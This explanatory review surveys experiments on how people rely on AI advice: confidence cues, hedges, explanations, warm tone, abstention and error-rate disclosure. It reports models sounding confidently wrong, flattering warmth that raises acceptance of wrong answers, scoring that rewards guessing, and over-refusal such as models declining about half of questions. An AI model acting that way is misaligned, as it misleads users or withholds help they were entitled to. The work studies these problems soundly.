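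Even with quick feedback, people can take a long time to detect a modest error rate. If an adviser is wrong one time in ten, someone who checks five answers has a 59% chance of finding no mistakes. After 100 checked answers from an adviser that is right 80% of the time, the observed rate could be eight points too high or too low. An expert who is right 90% of the time alone, and who needs an adviser that is right at least 84% of the time to break even, could use the 80% adviser for months without realising that it falls short. The expert could find out sooner from a published error rate based on thousands of cases, provided those cases resemble the expert's own.

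## Do confidence and explanations make wrong advice harder to reject?

An adviser's published error rate doesn't show which of its answers are wrong. The adviser's confidence in each answer could show this if it drops when the answer is wrong. But chatbots often sound equally sure of everything, and people find a wrong answer easier to believe when it sounds sure. Explanations may expose a flaw in the advice, but they may also make bad advice more persuasive.

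### What a good confidence cue can do

Suppose a person is right 75% of the time alone and an AI is right 80% of the time. The AI reports 95% confidence in half of its answers and 65% in the other half. It is calibrated, so 95% of the confident answers and 65% of the doubtful ones are right. If the person follows the confident answers and uses their own judgement for the rest, they will be right 85% of the time, which is better than working alone or always following the AI.

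An AI that was right 80% of the time and reported 80% confidence in every answer would be calibrated, but its confidence wouldn't help a person choose which answers to follow. Real models can have the same problem. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) studied a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI has to pick it out. GPT-4.1 assigned its choices an average probability of 97%, but only 53% of them were right. Rescaling the probabilities lowered the average to 53% but didn't make them any better at separating right choices from wrong ones.

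Even a cue that separates right advice from wrong helps only if the person can do better than the AI on its low-confidence answers. In the example, the person was equally good at both halves. Suppose instead that the questions that are harder for the AI are also harder for the person, who gets 90% of the easier half right and 60% of the harder half. The same strategy then yields 77.5%, while copying every answer would yield 80%. Poelitz and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues with a similar result. People accepted high-confidence recommendations more readily than low-confidence ones, but their decisions didn't improve, because they also struggled with the cases where the AI had low confidence.

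### Confidence as a sign of knowledge

People judge human advisers by their confidence too, a habit psychologists call the confidence heuristic. Price and Stone (2004) found that people tended to prefer an overconfident financial adviser to one whose confidence better matched the facts. The habit is reasonable when people who know more are also more confident, but it rewards advisers for sounding confident.

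Advisers can lose credibility when others discover that they were overconfident. Tenney and colleagues (2007) found that a witness who had been confidently wrong lost more credibility than one who had been wrong but unsure. That loss of credibility protects only people who learn about the error. Users of a chatbot often never find out, so they may keep treating its confidence as a sign that it is right.

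### What models know and what users think they know

Language models have some information about when they are likely to be wrong, but little of it reaches the user. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much is lost in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They defined a model's confidence as the probability it assigned to its own answer. Participants read the model's answer and explanation without seeing this number, then estimated how likely the answer was to be right.

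For a right and a wrong answer drawn at random, the model's confidence was higher for the right one about 75% of the time on multiple-choice questions and 78% on trivia. Participants' estimates were higher for the right one only about 59% or 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Participants also generally overestimated the models' accuracy. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were no better at judging the answers.

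The researchers then varied the wording and length of the explanations. Participants' estimates fell when answers began "I am not sure" and rose when answers began "I am sure" or the explanations were longer. The long versions were typically 64 to 115 words, while the shortest gave only the answer and a statement of confidence in about nine words. The extra text made participants more confident in the answers but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

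#### Matching the words to the model's confidence

Steyvers and colleagues also estimated what would happen if a model expressed doubt only when its confidence was low. They had assigned the wording without regard to confidence, so they looked only at the cases where the two happened to match. In these cases, participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

But their own answers were no more accurate. Most participants knew little about the subjects, which included physics and world history, and they gave the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Learning that an answer is doubtful doesn't tell people the right one. It might have helped people who could look the answer up, but the experiment didn't test that. It also had no group without AI, so it can't show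 net harm.

#### Why wrong answers sound sure

Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why models sound surer than they should. Developers train chatbots on people's ratings of answers, and people tend to prefer longer, more detailed explanations. A model also writes its explanation after settling on an answer, so it may produce whatever text best fits that answer, right or wrong. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, likewise found that language models systematically fail to convey their uncertainty, and warned that this could lead people to rely too much on wrong answers.

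Newer models can still make more errors without becoming much less certain. Poelitz and colleagues tested three, including GPT-5.5, and asked each to divide its confidence among all the pieces in the puzzle. Vague instructions made the models less accurate and, appropriately, less certain. But when the researchers added pieces that resembled the right one, the error rate rose from 19% to 50% while uncertainty hardly changed. GPT-4.1 often switched its main guess to a similar piece and was almost as sure of it as it had been of the right one. A user would have had little warning of these errors even if the model had reported its confidence faithfully.

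### "I'm not sure, but ..."

Kim and colleagues (2024) tested whether a few words of doubt protect people from wrong AI answers. Their 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Some had no AI, and the rest saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot, four of them right and four wrong. For some of the participants with AI, the researchers added hedges to some answers, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems ...") or in a general form ("It's unclear, but it seems like ..."). Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) later extended this experiment in *The Decision to Verify*.

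| | No AI | AI without hedges | First-person hedges | General hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 58% | 81% | 75% | 78% |
| Correct on all questions | 74% | 64% | 73% | 68% |

This experiment is one of the few to show clear net harm. When the AI didn't hedge, people who had it were ten percentage points less accurate than people who didn't. On the questions the AI got wrong, accuracy was 65% without AI and 33% with it, compared with 78% and 89% on the questions it got right. The AI would have had to be right about 75% of the time for people to do as well with it as without it. An AI that was right 90% of the time would have raised accuracy by about six points.

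The people without AI did so well partly because they could look things up. They reported searching the internet themselves for 93% of questions, compared with 19% for people who saw unhedged AI answers. Much of the harm may have come from people reading the AI's answer instead of searching.

First-person hedges raised accuracy by about nine points, almost to the level of people without AI. General hedges had a smaller effect that could be due to chance. Neither kind removed the harm when the AI was wrong. People who saw a wrong answer with a first-person hedge were right 52% of the time, still well below 65%. People who saw first-person hedges were also less inclined to use the system.

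#### Hedges in the wrong places

The hedges in that experiment didn't closely match the AI's errors, and they may have helped partly by making people more cautious in general, which is useful when an adviser is wrong half the time. Poelitz and colleagues compared well-placed hedges with realistic ones. They showed 210 people recorded exchanges from the puzzle, in which GPT-4.1 had picked the right piece 36% of the time, and asked whether they would accept each move. Most participants couldn't see the board, so they had to judge from the AI's messages alone.

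| What people saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message plus a precise description of the chosen piece | 79% | 57% |
| Description plus hedges that the researchers placed on wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| Description plus hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and the board itself | 65% | 30% |

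People who saw only the original message accepted right and wrong moves equally often. The AI had often repeated their own vague words, which gave them nothing to check. A precise description let them compare the piece it described with the one they wanted. This cut acceptance of wrong moves by 21 percentage points without reducing acceptance of right ones.

Hedges helped further when the researchers used the correct answers to put them on about half of the wrong moves, which no real system can do. When the hedges were placed using the model's own uncertainty, acceptance of right moves fell by 18 points compared with the description alone, while acceptance of wrong moves fell by only 7. The model's uncertainty was no better than chance at identifying its errors on the moves in this study, so the hedges fell mostly at random and discouraged people from accepting right moves as well as wrong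 ones. Such hedges would do more damage with a more accurate AI, because people would have more right moves to reject.

More detailed uncertainty cues don't necessarily help people reject wrong advice. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty on individual words or word fragments made people agree with an AI more often overall, with no sign that it helped them detect errors. Marking uncertainty about the relationships stated in an answer led people to click fewer links and do fewer web searches. They seem to have relied on the AI's own uncertainty markings instead of checking outside sources.

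### Can exaggerated confidence improve decisions?

If people ignore good advice because it sounds hesitant, an AI could help them by sounding more confident than it should. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with questions about the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, sarcasm in online comments and people's incomes. Participants marked their answer and confidence on a slider, saw the advice marked on the same slider, and could then change their response.

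The "AI" was the average answer of earlier participants, and its confidence was roughly calibrated. For half of the new participants, the researchers moved that confidence further from the midpoint, for example from 70% to 80%, without changing the recommended answer. Stanford HAI's *"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* (2022) reports that the exaggeration raised final accuracy by about 2% to 6%, depending on the task. In a follow-up with British participants, the gain was 8.5 points for paintings and 1.7 for cities. Each task had only about 50 participants, so the individual figures are rough, but the improvement was statistically significant when the researchers combined the American and British data.

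This worked because the adviser was more accurate than the people it advised. By the acceptance formula, if people become 10 percentage points more likely to accept advice, right or wrong, their accuracy rises by a tenth of the gap between the AI's accuracy and their own. The gain is about 2.6 points in the painting task, where the advice was right 90% of the time and people alone 64%, but only half a point in the sarcasm task, where the figures were 78% and 73%. General caution helped in the experiment by Kim and colleagues because the AI there was less accurate than people without it.

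#### What this means for calibration

The exaggeration spoiled the AI's calibration but kept its answers in the same order of confidence, so people could still see which advice deserved more trust. The rescaled probabilities in the puzzle task, by contrast, were right on average but poor at distinguishing wrong answers from right ones. For someone deciding which answers to accept, the order matters more than the exact numbers.

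Accurate probabilities matter when some mistakes are worse than others. A doctor who orders a scan whenever the chance of disease exceeds 20% needs a reported 15% to be accurate. If the same system advises novices and experts, displaying exaggerated confidence may also help the novices but lead the experts to abandon correct answers.

Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their method isn't ready for practical use and can mislead people. They didn't test experts or study how users adapt over time. Nobody told the participants which answers were right, so they couldn't catch the AI being confidently wrong. If Tenney's finding applies to machines, people who noticed such errors might stop trusting the AI's confidence, and the benefit would disappear.

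### Do explanations expose errors?

An explanation can help someone reject a wrong answer if checking the explanation is easier than solving the problem. For example, someone may spot a mistake in a sum written out line by line that they would miss if they saw only the total. Most explanations from AI systems are harder to check than that. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, a chatbot's arguments helped people recognize its false claims mainly when they were already confident in their own answers.

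Poelitz and colleagues cite work by Schemmer and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept correct recommendations but no more likely to reject incorrect ones. Such explanations would still raise overall accuracy, but they would not change the harm caused by incorrect recommendations.

Other explanations do increase that harm. In a study by Si and colleagues (2024), summarised by Yazan and colleagues, people checked factual claims either with ChatGPT's help or by reading Wikipedia passages. People with ChatGPT worked faster and were about as accurate overall. ChatGPT's explanations were useful when they were right, but they lowered people's accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong.

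Visual explanations don't clearly work better than written ones. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment with written hospital cases, some clinicians saw which parts of a chest X-ray had influenced the AI's prediction. When the model was systematically biased, these images didn't significantly reduce the harm, even though clinicians could have seen from them that the model was relying on irrelevant features. The clinicians remained less accurate than they were without AI.

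References to sources are a partial exception. According to the research summarised in *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), access to sources may help people identify incorrect answers, but citations can also increase trust in an answer that the sources barely support. Citations protect people who compare the source with the answer, but may increase trust among those who only notice that a citation is there.

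#### Bad explanations for good advice

An AI can also give a right answer with a misleading explanation, which may lead people to reject good advice. In *Explanations considered harmful*, Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues gave 22 master's students 19 logic puzzles and a simulated chatbot that was right on 13 of them. Six of the 13 right answers came with misleading explanations. In one puzzle, the chatbot correctly picked "flowers" as the odd word out, but said the other words were colours, when they were names of flowers.

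In a study that Cabitza and colleagues call exploratory, students solving puzzles were significantly less accurate when the AI gave a right answer with a misleading explanation than when it gave one with a good explanation. The difference was larger for weaker students. Students' confidence didn't differ significantly, so they may not have noticed that anything was wrong. But the good and bad explanations went with different puzzles, and if the puzzles with bad explanations were harder, the comparison overstates the harm. The AI's advice improved students' decisions on average even when the explanation was misleading, so the study isn't evidence that they would have done better without it.

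In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment with an unaided group. They asked 160 people to sort photographs of buildings into three architectural styles. The AI's advice was always right, but some participants saw explanations that described features of a different style. Everyone then classified more buildings without AI.

| Help during the task | Accuracy during the task | Accuracy afterwards, without AI |
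|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 51% |
| Correct advice only | 88% | 65% |
| Correct advice, correct explanation | 93% | 73% |
| Correct advice, incorrect explanation | 86% | 63% |

During the task, people given incorrect explanations did significantly worse than people given correct ones, but about as well as people given no explanation and far better than people with no AI. Correct advice was so useful here that an incorrect explanation removed little of its value.

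Spitzer and colleagues conclude that incorrect explanations damage what people learn, but their evidence is mixed. They predicted that people who had read incorrect explanations would be less accurate afterwards, but the differences from the other groups with AI could be due to chance. The evidence of damage was clearer when participants described the three styles in their own words. Those who had read incorrect explanations scored 55%, compared with 62% for those who had received advice alone. People with no AI scored 57%, so this is weak evidence that a bad explanation is worse than no adviser.

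The experiment included no wrong advice, so it can't show what happens when both the answer and the explanation are wrong. A person who has learned a false rule for recognising a style might be less able to reject a wrong answer that fits the rule.

### Does a friendly tone stop people checking?

Yazan and colleagues studied the effect of a chatbot's warm tone, which carries no information about accuracy. They asked 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country ranks second to Brazil in plant biodiversity. A chatbot based on GPT-4.1 gave each person three right answers and three wrong ones. About half the participants used a neutral version, and the rest used a warm one that opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered further help. Everyone could also consult any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

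When the chatbot was wrong, the odds that a person would agree with it were about twice as high for the warm version as for the neutral one. If half of people would accept a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot, about two thirds would accept it from the warm one. The true effect could be anywhere from very small to nearly a fourfold increase in the odds.

Yazan and colleagues emphasise that warmth had a statistically significant effect only on wrong answers. But the estimated effect on right answers was almost as large and narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. The results fit the simpler idea that a friendly tone, like exaggerated confidence, makes people more willing to accept advice, whether it is right or wrong.

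Warmth had no significant effect on accuracy. People could still have agreed with the warm chatbot more often, since each question had four options and some who accepted its wrong answer might otherwise have chosen a different wrong one. The experiment had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show that the chatbot left people worse off than having none.

The friendly tone didn't measurably change how much people checked, either. Checking was mostly a personal habit. 82 people visited at least one ordinary website for all six questions, while 63 never visited any. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere. There was no detectable difference in how often people checked the chatbot's right and wrong answers.

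Explicit doubt may have more influence than tone on whether people check an answer. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people who saw first-person hedges reported searching the internet for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the unhedged ones.

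## Would people do better if the AI sometimes declined to answer?

People can still copy a hedged answer. An AI could instead give no answer when its advice would probably do harm, which computer scientists call abstention or selective prediction. This works only if the system can identify those cases and if people who get no answer decide as well as they would have without any AI.

### When should the AI give advice?

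An AI should advise on a decision only if the expected help exceeds the expected harm. Suppose someone answers 100 questions, each with several possible answers, and would get 60% right alone. The AI is right 95% of the time on 80 of the questions but only 20% of the time on the other 20. When the two disagree, the person switches to the AI's answer 80% of the time, whether or not it is right. The person and the AI make errors independently.

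| | 80 questions the AI is good at | 20 questions the AI is bad at | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without advice | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Gained by accepting right advice | 24.3 | 1.3 | 25.6 |
| Lost by accepting wrong advice | 1.9 | 7.7 | 9.6 |
| Correct with advice on every question | 70.4 | 5.6 | 76 |
| Correct if the AI gives no answer to the 20 | 70.4 | 12 | 82.4 |

Advice on every question raises the score from 60 to 76, so it does no net harm here. Declining to answer the 20 questions where advice does harm adds another 6.4 correct answers.

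Whether the AI should decline to answer depends on the person's accuracy as well as its own. Someone who would get 97% of the questions right alone would do better without advice even on the 80 questions where the AI is right 95% of the time. Someone who would get only 10% of the hard 20 right would gain from advice on those too. An AI that declines based only on its own confidence will therefore do so too often for some people and too rarely for others. As the break-even formula shows, people who can tell good advice from bad can also benefit from a less accurate AI.

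The AI doesn't have to choose perfectly which questions to decline. In the example, declining one of the 20 bad questions adds 0.32 correct answers on average, and declining one of the 80 good ones subtracts 0.28. If the AI declined all 20 bad questions and, by mistake, 22 of the good ones, the person's score would still be slightly above 76. But if it declined 20 questions at random, the score would fall to about 73.

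### How a system decides when to decline

The simplest method is a confidence threshold. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) used one to sort photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti. The AI scored each photograph from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to contain an animal, and passed it to a person if the score fell within a middle band. The researchers set the band by comparing the AI's accuracy with people's on photographs that people had already labelled. The AI passed fewer than 1% of about 150,000 test photographs to people. It was right on 97.8% of the photographs it kept, but would have been right on only 57.7% of those it passed to people.

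A program can ask a language model the same question more than once and decline to answer if the responses disagree. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that one model, asked three times for Kalai's birthday, gave three different dates, all wrong. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), by the same researchers, tests this method on 4,326 factual questions with four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. It reduced the number of wrong answers from every model, but also the number of right ones.

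Developers can also train a model to decline questions it tends to get wrong, or adjust when it answers to suit a particular user. *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022) describes a program that learns from a person's past decisions and estimates when that person will accept advice. It gives a recommendation only if one of its rules covers the case and the person is at least 50% likely to accept. It also takes into account the trouble of resolving a disagreement. This method comes closer to weighing help against harm than a confidence threshold does, but it requires a record of the person's decisions, which a chatbot doesn't have for a new user.

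#### When the model is confidently wrong

These methods fail when nothing marks a wrong answer as doubtful. The model that gave three different birthdays also counted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in ten trials, and each time it answered either two or three, when the word contains one. Because the ten answers included only two different numbers, two answers picked at random would match at least 44% of the time, and a program that checked for agreement would then let the error through.

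A model may fail to decline even when it can recognise the problem. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked six mostly older models about terms and entities that don't exist. The models invented an answer 33.4% of the time when asked what the thing meant, but wrongly said yes or made something up only 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed. Models that declined more questions about nonexistent concepts also tended to decline more about real ones, so some of their apparent caution was a general reluctance to answer.

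### Why language models guess

Kalai and colleagues trace models' wrong answers partly to the first stage of training. A model can learn spelling from regular patterns, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday that way. They show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage.

Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most tests of AI give developers little reason to do so. A right answer usually earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A model with a 10% chance of being right would therefore average 0.1 points by guessing and none by declining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. On a test called SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini scored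 slightly higher for accuracy than GPT-5-mini, even though it got more than three quarters of the questions wrong and GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors.

They propose telling the model what a wrong answer costs. If a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1−t), a model that is right with probability p expects

p − (1−p) × t/(1−t)

Suppose a model earns one point for a right answer, earns nothing for declining, and loses t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a confidence threshold. Its expected score from answering is above zero only if its chance of being right is greater than t. With a threshold of 90%, the model loses 9 points for a wrong answer, so it should answer only if it is more than 90% likely to be right. For a user who can't tell good advice from bad, setting t to the user's own accuracy gives the same policy as weighing help against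 harm, which is to answer only when the model is more likely to be right than the user.

In the 2026 experiment, all four models declined more often when the stated penalty was higher. With a penalty of 3 or 9 points, they still scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question. Withholding inconsistent answers raised their scores under these rules but lowered their ordinary accuracy, which supports the argument that ordinary scoring discourages developers from adopting a method that prevents errors. The experiment used finished models, however, so it doesn't show how much less a model would guess if its developers trained it for the new scoring.

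#### How current models do

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge that Artificial Analysis launched in October 2026, scores a model by subtracting its percentage of wrong answers from its percentage of right ones, with no penalty for declining. Claude Fable 5.1 gets the most questions right, 68%, but its net score of 46 means it gets about 22% wrong. It declines or only partly answers the remaining 10%. Gemini 4 Carbon has a higher net score, 54. Its published scores imply that it gets about 59% right and 5% wrong, and declines or only partly answers more than a third.

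Whether Gemini or Claude would serve a user better depends on what the user does with the unanswered questions. Someone who copies every full answer and works out the rest alone would be more accurate with Gemini if they got more than about 35% of the unanswered questions right, and with Claude if they got fewer.

Models that carry out tasks also make mistakes about when to hold back. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. One version in each pair called for action and the other for holding back. The best model handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs, and the average was 45.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 got almost the same share of pairs right but made different errors. Gemini was right on 90.5% of the tasks that called for action and 65.4% of those that called for holding back, while Opus was right on 76.5% and 79.0%. Google and Anthropic have since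 released stronger models.

### Does selective advice improve people's decisions?

*Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) gives the clearest evidence that people can do better when an AI sometimes declines to answer. Noti and Chen asked 1,096 people to estimate how likely each of 50 criminal defendants was to break the terms of release before trial. Participants gave their own estimate first and could revise it if they then saw an algorithm's estimate. A program trained on other people's earlier estimates to predict when the algorithm would be more accurate than the person showed the algorithm's estimate in only 37% of cases.

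| When participants saw the algorithm's estimate | Score (1 minus squared error) | How far they moved towards it |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | – |
| Always | 0.770 | 0.32 |
| In randomly chosen cases | 0.755 | 0.77 |
| In cases the program chose | 0.781 | 0.81 |
| Only when it was in fact more accurate | 0.825 | 0.79 |

Constant advice helped overall, reducing people's squared error by 18% compared with no advice, but the program's selective advice reduced it by 22%. The last row shows how much a perfect choice of cases could add. No real system could achieve this, because the researchers used the defendants' actual outcomes to decide when to show the estimate.

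Selective advice also preserved people's useful habit of sometimes estimating a defendant's risk as zero. People working alone did this for 10.5% of defendants, and their estimates for these defendants were more accurate than usual. The algorithm never gave a zero. People who always saw its estimates almost stopped giving zeros, even in their first estimates, while those who saw only selected estimates still gave zeros 11% of the time.

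But when the researchers counted an estimate above 30% as high risk, people with selective advice missed 51% of the defendants who went on to break the terms, compared with 36% for people working alone and 42% for those with constant advice. They wrongly labelled 23% of the other defendants high risk, compared with 53% for people working alone and 38% for those with constant advice. A court that worried more about missing risky defendants than about wrongly labelling others might not consider this an improvement.

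### Silence as a signal

Two experiments suggest that people who know an AI has declined to answer decide differently than they would without an AI. Developers often estimate the benefit of letting an AI decline to answer by combining its past answers with decisions that people made without it, which assumes there is no such difference.

Bondi and colleagues showed 198 people 80 of the photographs that their AI had deferred to a human, with four kinds of message. People were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% when the message said only that the AI had deferred. The researchers suggest that the message warned people that the photograph was difficult, so they looked harder.

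Adding the AI's doubtful guess made people less accurate. When they saw the guess alone, their accuracy was 8.7 percentage points lower on photographs the AI got wrong and 5.1 points higher on those it got right. The researchers chose photographs so that the AI was right on exactly half. The AI was right on 57.7% of all the photographs it passed on to people, and at that rate the same effects would lower overall accuracy by less than one point.

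In medicine, people responded less helpfully when the AI declined to answer. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) followed up their earlier experiment with written hospital cases by asking 259 clinicians which of three treatments each patient needed. Every clinician decided three cases alone and then six with an AI. For about half the clinicians, the AI withheld predictions that were mostly wrong and displayed a message that it was deferring to them. The table covers only the predictions that the system would withhold, about 89% of which were wrong.

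| | No AI | AI showed its predictions | AI withheld them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Gave a treatment the patient didn't need | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed a treatment the patient needed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions removed nearly all the unnecessary treatment that the AI had caused, but none of the missed treatment. Clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it didn't mean this. They may also have focused on the conditions for which the AI did give a prediction. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice and by 2 points among those who had, but the researchers didn't design the study to compare these groups.

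The evidence that abstention restored some accuracy is weaker than it looks in the table. Jabbour and colleagues compared each AI group with the baseline but didn't compare the two groups with each other. Accuracy with no AI was significantly higher than with the AI's wrong predictions, but not significantly higher than with abstention. The cases without AI also always came first, so tiredness could explain some of the gap between them and the later cases. The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold. A real system wouldn't have those diagnoses, so it would let some wrong predictions through.

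Even a reaction this large would not necessarily cancel the benefit of abstention. If the AI's refusal made the person in the worked example seven percentage points less accurate on the 20 questions it declined, their score would fall from 82.4 to 81, still well above the 76 with constant advice.

### Trust in the answers that remain

People may pay more attention to advice if they get it less often. In Noti and Chen's experiment, people moved 32% of the way towards the algorithm's estimate when they saw it every time, but 77% of the way when they saw it only in random cases. In the random group, people who happened to get less advice followed it more closely. Noti and Chen call this a scarcity effect. The effect had little to do with the quality of the advice, since people followed advice given in random cases almost as closely as advice given in well-chosen ones.

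Extra trust helps if the remaining answers are good. If the person in the example accepted 90% instead of 80% of the advice on the 80 questions, the score would rise from 82.4 to 85.2. But they would also be more likely to accept the four wrong answers that the system failed to withhold.

#### Who becomes more willing to take advice?

Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) found in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* that the effect of abstention depends on how expert people think they are. Their main analysis covers 455 people who made eight decisions about matters such as credit cards, debt and retirement. Each decision had four or five options, two of which were equally good. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's advice and could then change their choice. Nobody told them which options were good.

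The researchers randomly assigned participants to an AI that always gave advice or one that sometimes declined. They told the second group that the AI would give advice when it judged its input beneficial, but it actually displayed "No advice available" on two randomly chosen decisions from the third through the sixth. On the last two decisions, the AI always recommended to both groups a good option other than the one the participant had chosen.

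| | AI always advised | AI sometimes declined |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted advice: 115 people who rated themselves most expert | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Accepted advice: the other 340 | 73.4% | 68.1% |
| Mental burden (1 to 5): most expert | 2.64 | 2.14 |
| Mental burden (1 to 5): others | 2.81 | 2.81 |

The difference between the two groups' reactions was statistically significant, but the drop of about five points among the less confident could be due to chance. People's accuracy on their first answers didn't predict how they reacted, so their reactions seem to have depended on their belief in their own expertise.

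Abstention seems to have kept self-rated experts from losing interest in the advice. When these participants had first chosen a poor option, they accepted advice at similar rates before any abstentions, 57% with an AI that always gave advice and 61% with one that sometimes declined. Afterwards, acceptance fell to 41% with constant advice but was 67% with the AI that sometimes declined. An exploratory analysis also suggests that abstention improved the experts' final choices more than other participants'.

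Wolczynski and colleagues propose that confident people find it tiring to keep weighing an AI's recommendations against their own judgement, and that they get a rest when it occasionally declines to answer. The lower burden among experts fits this, but the researchers estimate that it raised experts' acceptance by only 2.3 percentage points, compared with a total difference of 15. Their calculation also assumed that any other effect of abstention was the same for experts and non-experts, so it couldn't reveal another reason why the two groups differed. Participants reported the burden only after they had finished, so their earlier choices could have influenced their answers.

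The scarcity effect may not be the explanation either, since experts' confidence in the AI's recommendations didn't rise detectably when it sometimes declined. Another possibility is that constant advice annoyed the experts, because on two decisions, the AI that always advised recommended the other good option even to people who had already chosen well. People who met more disagreement didn't become detectably less receptive, but a group of 115 experts may be too small to reveal such an effect.

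The AI's advice was always appropriate, including the answers it withheld, so the experiment doesn't test whether abstention prevents harm. The results show only that abstention can make confident people more receptive to later advice.

### Lost help and less careful alternatives

An AI that declines too often loses much of its benefit. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5-Mini each declined about half the questions. Declining can also reduce false answers with almost no loss of correct ones. Two smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each gave correct descriptions 38.8% of the time, but Llama declined more of the rest and gave false descriptions 30% of the time, compared with 59% for Gemma.

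*KGHaluBench* recommends that when a model declines to answer, it also suggest where to find the answer. This could make up for some of the help lost by declining, especially for people who would otherwise have copied a wrong answer without searching. It would help less when a doctor has to decide at once, or when no accessible source answers the question.

Users may also take a declined question to another AI that answers everything. If the person in the worked example did this for all 20 declined questions, and the second AI was also right on only 20% of them, the score would return to 76. Wolczynski and colleagues cite research by Wester and colleagues (2024) and Zheng and colleagues (2025) in which refusals frustrated users. But those refusals were on safety grounds, which people may resent more than an admission of ignorance, and frustrated users may not switch to another AI.

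## Do warnings, stated error rates or answering first protect people?

Developers often warn users that a chatbot can be wrong, and some publish how often it errs. Warnings and stated error rates have reduced harm in some experiments and failed in others. Organisations can also ask people to answer before they see the AI's advice, but people who do this still give up correct answers after seeing it.

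### Stating how often the AI is right

In the American game show *To Tell the Truth*, three contestants claimed to be the same person, and two were lying. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, had 545 people read five transcripts from the show's first season and guess who was telling the truth. For each transcript, participants then saw the guess of an AI based on GPT-4 and could keep their own guess or switch. The researchers had chosen sets of five transcripts on which the AI was right once, twice or three times, and they told about half the participants how many it had got right.

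| AI's accuracy | Did participants know it? | Correct alone | Correct after seeing the AI's guesses | Switched to a different guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No (91 people) | 30.1% | 25.5% | 22% |
| 20% | Yes (91) | 25.5% | 25.1% | 14% |
| 40% | No (89) | 39.8% | 37.5% | 24% |
| 40% | Yes (90) | 41.8% | 44.0% | 17% |
| 60% | No (94) | 37.4% | 47.9% | 25% |
| 60% | Yes (90) | 36.2% | 46.2% | 23% |

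When people didn't know how bad the worst AI was, using it lowered their accuracy by 4.6 percentage points, a statistically significant drop. The accuracy of those who knew hardly changed, and Bhattacharya and colleagues conclude that disclosure prevented the loss. But the two groups finished almost level, at 25.5% and 25.1%, because the uninformed group happened to start out more accurate. It therefore had more correct answers to lose, which may partly explain why its accuracy fell more.

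The results for the 40% AI are somewhat better evidence for disclosure. People who knew its accuracy finished 6.5 points ahead of those who didn't, a significant difference, although they were already 2 points ahead before seeing any advice. Those who didn't know lost about 2 points by consulting the AI, and those who knew gained about 2. Switching less often would only have shrunk the loss, so people who knew the accuracy may also have chosen more carefully when to switch. But the loss and the gain could each be due to chance.

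Disclosure seems to have worked by correcting overestimates of the AI's accuracy. Participants who weren't told the accuracy thought on average that their AI had been right on about three of the five transcripts, whichever AI they had. Disclosure therefore made people more cautious about the two weaker AIs. They used the AI that was right 60% of the time about as much either way, since its accuracy matched what they already expected.

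The figure participants received was unusually informative because it described the AI's performance on the same transcripts they were given. A published error rate comes from other cases, which may be easier or harder. Even so, people who knew that the AI had been right only one time in five replaced their own guess with its guess on 14% of transcripts.

### Warning people that the AI makes mistakes

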